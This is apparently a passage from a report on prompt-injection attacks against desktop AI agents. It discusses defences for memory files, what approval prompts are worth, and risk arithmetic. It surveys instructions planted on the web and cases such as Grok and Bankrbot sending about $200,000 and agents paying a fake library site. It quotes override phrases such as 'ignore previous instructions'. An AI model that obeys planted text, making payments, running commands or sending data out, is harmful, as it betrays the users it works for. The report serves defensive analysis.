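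Chen and colleagues tested five ways of protecting the memory file against six kinds of change. Making the file read-only stopped direct edits but not its replacement or deletion. Three stricter controls, including AppArmor and Landlock (Linux systems for restricting what a program can do), stopped all six. But they also blocked an update that the operator had approved, so an agent under them would be unable to form any new memories, true or false.

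Detecting the change afterwards was no easier.

| Method | What it looks for | Attacks caught | False alarms in normal sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Features of each write, such as size and timing | 15 of the 23 it could judge | 3 of 60 |

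STIDE caught every attack but raised an alarm in nearly every harmless session. AIDE raised 32 false alarms, one in each of the 32 sessions in which the agent had legitimately updated its own files, so it was detecting updates. The decision tree raised few false alarms but covered only some kinds of attack, and it caught 27% of all 55 attacks.

Backups worked best. Chen and colleagues restored the files after all eight attacks they tried when a separate account held the backups, but a hijacked agent could destroy backups kept under its own account. The owner still has to know that something went wrong and identify the most recent copy without the attacker's changes, since an older one would lose legitimate updates.

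The tests confirm that the attacker's text stayed in the files, but a later model might read the text and ignore it. The normal sessions came from four chosen kinds of work, so the false-alarm rates may differ for real users. Chen and colleagues expect the basic trade-off, but not the exact numbers, to hold on Windows and macOS.

They suggest treating an update to the agent's memory or instructions as a separate decision, for example by sending it through a trusted program that the agent doesn't control. The attacker would then have to get the change past that program as well as hijack the agent. This would be most useful for standing instructions, which change rarely enough that the user could reasonably confirm each change. Confirming every note the agent took would soon become tiresome.

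### What an approval prompt is worth

An approval prompt requires the attacker to get past a person. The RedTeamCUA results give an idea of how much that could matter. OpenAI's Operator carried out 7.6% of the attacks if the user refused every harmful step, and 30.9% if she approved everything. Suppose she approves a share s of the harmful requests, and treat each attack as a single decision. The success rate is then roughly

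7.6% + s × (30.9% − 7.6%)

A user who approves half of the prompts would face a rate of about 19%, and one who approves nine in ten would face about 29%, almost the same as with no prompts.

The value of s is therefore what matters, but the security researchers who criticise prompts have offered little evidence about it. Goel lists "approval fatigue" as a weakness of human review, meaning that people approve without thinking after too many requests, but he doesn't measure it. Weizman didn't measure it either when he criticised trust prompts.

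The share of all prompts that people approve wouldn't show how often they would approve an attack. Most requests in ordinary work are harmless, so a user who approves 95% of them could be refusing every attack or never reading the prompts. A useful experiment would insert harmful requests into people's normal work, when they are thinking about something else, and count how many they allow.

A prompt also helps only if the user can recognise the harmful action. She has a decent chance when an agent that is supposed to summarise her email asks to install a program, but much less when an agent asks to save a script she requested, as in PromptFiction. Goel adds that approval doesn't prevent mistakes in operations the user has already approved. An attacker who stays within an earlier permission may never trigger a prompt.

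The approval prompt must also appear where the attacker can't answer it. In ThisBash, the malicious extension could click "Allow" itself. If the operating system had displayed the prompt outside the browser, the attacker would have had to get past Windows or macOS too.

Automatic approval removes the person from most of these decisions. Instead of an inattentive user, the attacker needs an action that a second AI system will accept. If the two systems made independent mistakes, an attack that fooled each of them 10% of the time would get past both only 1% of the time. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a harmful command that one model mistakes for a sensible part of the task may well fool another. Friendly Fire, for example, got past the automatic checks in both Claude Code and Codex.

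A second model, though, can examine every command in a task that runs for hours without getting bored. Switching to automatic approval gives up real protection for someone who reads each request carefully, but it is probably safer for someone who would press "Allow" every time.

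## How likely are such attacks in practice?

Successful attacks on desktop agents through planted text are probably still rare. Researchers have searched billions of web pages and found thousands of instructions aimed at AI systems, but very few were meant to steal data or run a command, and the researchers named no victims. In the clearest thefts by prompt injection, attackers took cryptocurrency from agents that ran online, not on anyone's own computer. Someone an attacker has singled out faces much more risk than the average user. The average risk could also change quickly, because it depends on what attackers choose to try as well as on how well agents resist.

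### Multiplying three chances

An attacker who can only plant text needs the agent to meet the text and comply with it, and then needs the agent's permissions to allow the harmful act. The chance of harm to one target is

P(harm) = P(meets) × P(complies | meets) × P(allowed | meets and complies)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance that an agent complies once it has encountered the text. The conditions matter because people who let an agent browse the web unattended may also tend to give it broad permissions. The last factor could then be higher among agents that encounter the text than among agents in general.

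Suppose an attacker plants instructions on pages that 2% of 100,000 agent users will send their agents to. The agents comply 1% of the time, and the permissions allow the harm in 30% of those cases. All three numbers are invented. They give

0.02 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00006

per target, or six expected victims in 100,000. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anything from about 160 victims to one victim in every four or five such campaigns. The calculation is therefore more useful for seeing which factor matters than for predicting a number.

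The 100,000 people in this example all run an agent, but an attacker usually can't pick such people out. If only one in 100 of the people he reaches runs one, he has to reach 10 million to get the same six victims, so the number of people who use desktop agents matters as much as any of the three chances. GitHub stars and download counts are poor measures of that number, since one person can download a program many times and never run it. Forever Security has data on actual use, but only from companies that pay it to monitor their agents. About a quarter of those agents' sessions open a browser, according to Help Net Security, so even among people who use agents at work, most sessions may never load a poisoned web page.

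### Fifty tries at one person

An attacker with a particular victim in mind can do much better. If her agent reads every message she receives, he doesn't have to wait for it to find his text, and the first factor is 1. With the other two invented numbers unchanged, each message has a chance of

0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003

If he sends 50 messages and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, his chance of at least one success is

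1 − (1 − 0.003)^50 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. That is more than 2,000 times the risk to each person in the mass campaign, although the agent is no easier to fool.

Real attempts are not independent, though. The victim's permissions are the same for the 50th message as for the first. If the 30% means that three users in ten have a set-up that allows the harm, the attacker can never do better than 30%, however often he writes:

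0.3 × (1 − 0.99^50) ≈ 0.12

The two formulas give similar results after 50 messages, but after 500 the first gives 78% and the second 30%. A model that ignores a message once will probably ignore it again, which is one reason repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than they would have if the attempts were independent. Sending 50 strange emails may well attract attention, too.

An attacker who adapts is less likely to need 50 attempts. He can practise on his own copy of the agent until he finds wording that works. Suppose, again with an invented number, that this raises compliance from 1% to 20%. A single message then has a 6% chance of success, and five messages have about a 20% chance, even if the victim's permissions don't change between messages. He can also start with a harmless request, such as opening a page on his server. If the server logs a visit, he knows that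 her agent follows his wording and can send the harmful version next.

Practice also helps in a mass campaign, where raising the agent's compliance rate to 20% would increase the expected number of victims from six to 120. But users of the same agent share its weaknesses, so the actual number may be in the hundreds or zero. A single update by the agent's maker can also end the campaign.

### What people have planted on websites

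*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) counted planted instructions on the public web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and removed tutorials and articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

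Most of the people who wrote these instructions had aims other than theft. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction for an AI system to return random numbers. Many site owners wanted to stop AI companies from collecting their text, or to catch bots that fill in forms. About 1,500 instructions were written to promote something, such as a product or a job candidate. Only 157 were written to make a system run a command, such as one that deletes every file, and only 13 were requests for data. Nine of those 13 were requests only for the AI system's own standing instructions.

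The 157 commands were on 141 pages. Even if all of these pages came from the archive, they would make up only one in 8.5 million of its pages. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would come across one about every 230 years. Agents don't browse at random, and an attacker can try to put a page where the right agents will look, but this takes work.

An agent that works from screenshots sees only what a user would see, so it would miss most of these instructions. More than half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but the browser doesn't display. Others were in comments in the page's code or in text too small to see. In all, a person looking at the page would have missed about 87% of them. An agent that reads the page's code could still see the comments and the tiny text.

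Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow planted instructions. They took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs. The two models with private weights did so in five of 800 runs, or 0.6%. Models complied most often when they received the page as bare text, without the code that shows which parts are hidden. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

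The 0.6% figure is close to the invented 1% in the examples, but it measures something different. The models had no tools, so they could do no damage, and a model may be much more likely to follow an instruction to answer in German than one to delete files. The planted instructions were also crude, and a practised attacker would write better ones.

The count leaves out the best attacks. A keyword search finds phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which mostly come from attackers who made little effort. It would probably have missed Zenity Labs' instructions for Comet, which were in Hebrew, Friendly Fire, which contained no explicit orders to the agent, and the AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, which looked like an engineering guide. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss disguised and non-English text, and that a site could show instructions to AI agents while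 sending the archive a clean page. The archive also doesn't include private email or calendars.

### Pranks, experiments and weapons

Google searched monthly snapshots of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. Its Gemini model sorted the matches, and people then reviewed them. Most of the prompts it found were pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep agents away. One site lured AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data, and some contained commands to delete everything on the user's machine. Google thought most of the malicious prompts were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It found no significant number of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

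Google's most worrying figure is a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more pessimistic in March 2026. It wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponising prompt injection and described 12 cases from its monitoring of the web. The attackers wanted agents to do things like buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 classed 14.2% of what it found as attempts to destroy data, whereas commands of any kind made up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection.

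The gap is hard to explain because Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages its percentages describe. It also rates severity by what the attacker wanted, not by what an agent could do. A hidden instruction to delete "your database" counts as critical, even on a page that no agent with access to a database will ever read.

The security firm Forcepoint published 10 more cases in April, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It found them by looking for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". One was a command to delete files and folders, which Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani thinks a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor could pick up while doing research on the web. Another was a request for a $5,000 PayPal transfer. One of Unit 42's cases has the same amount and payment service, so the two firms may have found the same text.

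In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Sewani argues that the exact amount, address and steps show the payload was ready to use in an attack. This isn't very convincing, because someone playing a joke or running an experiment could be just as exact. Google's explanation fits most of these pages better.

At least one of the attacks Unit 42 describes had a commercial motive and took some effort to build. The page is an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contains 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, some hidden in invisible text and others in code that runs only after the page has loaded. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a real system for checking advertisements.

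### Attackers who wanted money

In July 2026 the security firm Zscaler reported on two websites that were more clearly built to exploit agents. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one that offered a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The site's owner had filled the page with hidden search terms, including an error message a programmer might look up, so that it would rank higher in search results. This deals with the attacker's first problem, because the agents that arrive are looking for this kind of software.

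A human visitor saw a request to pay for a "developer key". Off-screen text gave agents step-by-step instructions for paying, including code to transfer 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the amount low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. The firm then built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it on 26 models. Four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

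The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment of the amount the site asked for. Because ether payments are public, this is better evidence than most studies can offer. It suggests that the site had few or no victims when Zscaler checked. The attacker needed a programmer whose agent held cryptocurrency and could spend it without asking, and there are probably few of those. Each victim would also have brought in only $5.

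Two thefts in May 2026 were far more profitable. They involved Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an agent that manages cryptocurrency wallets and takes orders through posts. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, so Grok had one too. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and published the result, an order to Bankrbot to transfer three billion units of the currency DRB. Bankrbot then sent about $200,000 to the attacker. Bankr's developer said that 80% had since been returned.

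The attack needed Grok's wallet to hold a membership token that unlocked larger transfers. The Insider reports that the attacker had noticed the token there beforehand, while Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that he sent it to the wallet himself. If the second account is right, he could supply the permission the theft required. He also didn't have to wait for an agent to find his text, since Grok replies to people who write to it, so the only uncertainty was whether the agent would comply. Bankr had once blocked orders from Grok's replies to prevent such attacks, but the latest version lacked the block.

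On 20 May the founder of the security firm SlowMist drew attention to another theft from Bankr. Bankr confirmed losses from 14 wallets and promised to compensate its users, according to The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach*, which puts the total at $170,000 or more. The article's account, including the Morse code, is so similar to accounts of the first theft that it may have mixed up some details of the two. If it hasn't, the block that Bankr restored after the first theft didn't solve the problem.

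The table sets these events beside two from personal computers, the Nx malware and the planted AGENTS.md file.

| Event | What the attacker got | What AI agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Login tokens, keys and private code | Searched some computers for files, with poor results |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | About $200,000, most of it returned | Passed on an order and carried it out |
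| Bankr wallets, May 2026 | At least $170,000 | Apparently much the same |
| Fake Python library, July 2026 | No payment of the amount requested | Paid in Zscaler's tests with four of 26 models |
| Planted AGENTS.md, October 2026 | Nothing | Tried to install malware, but security software stopped it |

Only Nx combines a real loss with agents on people's own computers, and there the attacker already had code running.

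Other criminals have used the same method. In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described a financially motivated gang that compromises widely used software packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the gang's malware, Dustmaker, steals passwords and keys and plants files in the hidden project folders of AI coding assistants. The gang also sells stolen logins for AI tools to other criminals. The article describes the planted files as a way to blend in with a programmer's ordinary files, and doesn't report whether any agent followed instructions in them. But the gang clearly knows where agents' files are stored, and its malware is now open source, so others can copy the method.

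### What the small number of losses means

Successful demonstrations have been much easier to find than victims. By Constantin's count, four research teams successfully attacked AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One possible explanation is that victims have gone unnoticed, since a theft through an agent can look like the agent's normal work. When someone later misuses a stolen password, the victim has no particular reason to suspect a calendar event from the month before. The thefts from Bankr came to light partly because cryptocurrency transfers are public, unlike most thefts of files.

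A simple calculation shows how much poor detection could hide. Suppose each theft through a desktop agent has a 1% chance of becoming a publicly confirmed case, independently of the others. After n thefts, the chance that nobody has confirmed any of them is

0.99^n

Suppose each theft had a 1% chance of becoming public, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that none became public would then be 37% for 100 thefts and 5% for 300. An absence of public reports would therefore be consistent with 100 thefts, but unlikely if there had been many more than 300. These results depend heavily on the assumed 1%. If one theft in ten became public, even 30 thefts would be unlikely to go entirely unreported.

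The products are also very new. Khodayari and colleagues' archive dates from October 2025, a month before OpenClaw appeared and five months before Anthropic brought screen control to Claude's desktop app. People who wrote instructions for AI systems then mostly had in mind programs that collect or summarise web pages. A search of a version of the archive from the end of 2026 could give quite different results.

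Criminals may also have had easier ways to make money. Someone who can get passwords from a phishing email has little reason to learn how a particular agent reads calendar events. Google similarly argues that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that until recently injection was exotic and even a hijacked agent often failed to carry out the harmful act. Google expects both obstacles to shrink as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to automate their own work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for these attacks. If attacks have been few mainly because they took too much effort for the reward, their low number is weak evidence that the agents are safe.

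Still, there are good reasons to take the low number of known victims seriously. Security firms have been looking hard for victims, and those that sell protection for agents have a commercial incentive to publicize any they find. Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler all searched live websites and published their findings, but none reported a victim. In the case of the fake Python library, poor detection can't explain the lack of known victims, because any payments would have been public.

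Criminals already know about the method. When a public post could get Bankrbot to send money from a wallet, someone found this out and used it. If stealing through desktop agents were equally easy, more people would probably have tried it. The extra requirements probably explain much of the difference. A thief who hijacks a desktop agent has to find a user with the right set-up, get something valuable out of the user's computer and then turn it into money, whereas Bankrbot sent the money directly to the thief.

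The lack of known victims is stronger evidence against mass campaigns than against targeted attacks. A campaign that robbed hundreds of people would probably leave a pattern that a bank, an AI company or a security firm could recognise, and investigators could find the planted text on a public page. An attacker who sends an invitation to a single executive leaves far less to find, and may delete the invitation afterwards.
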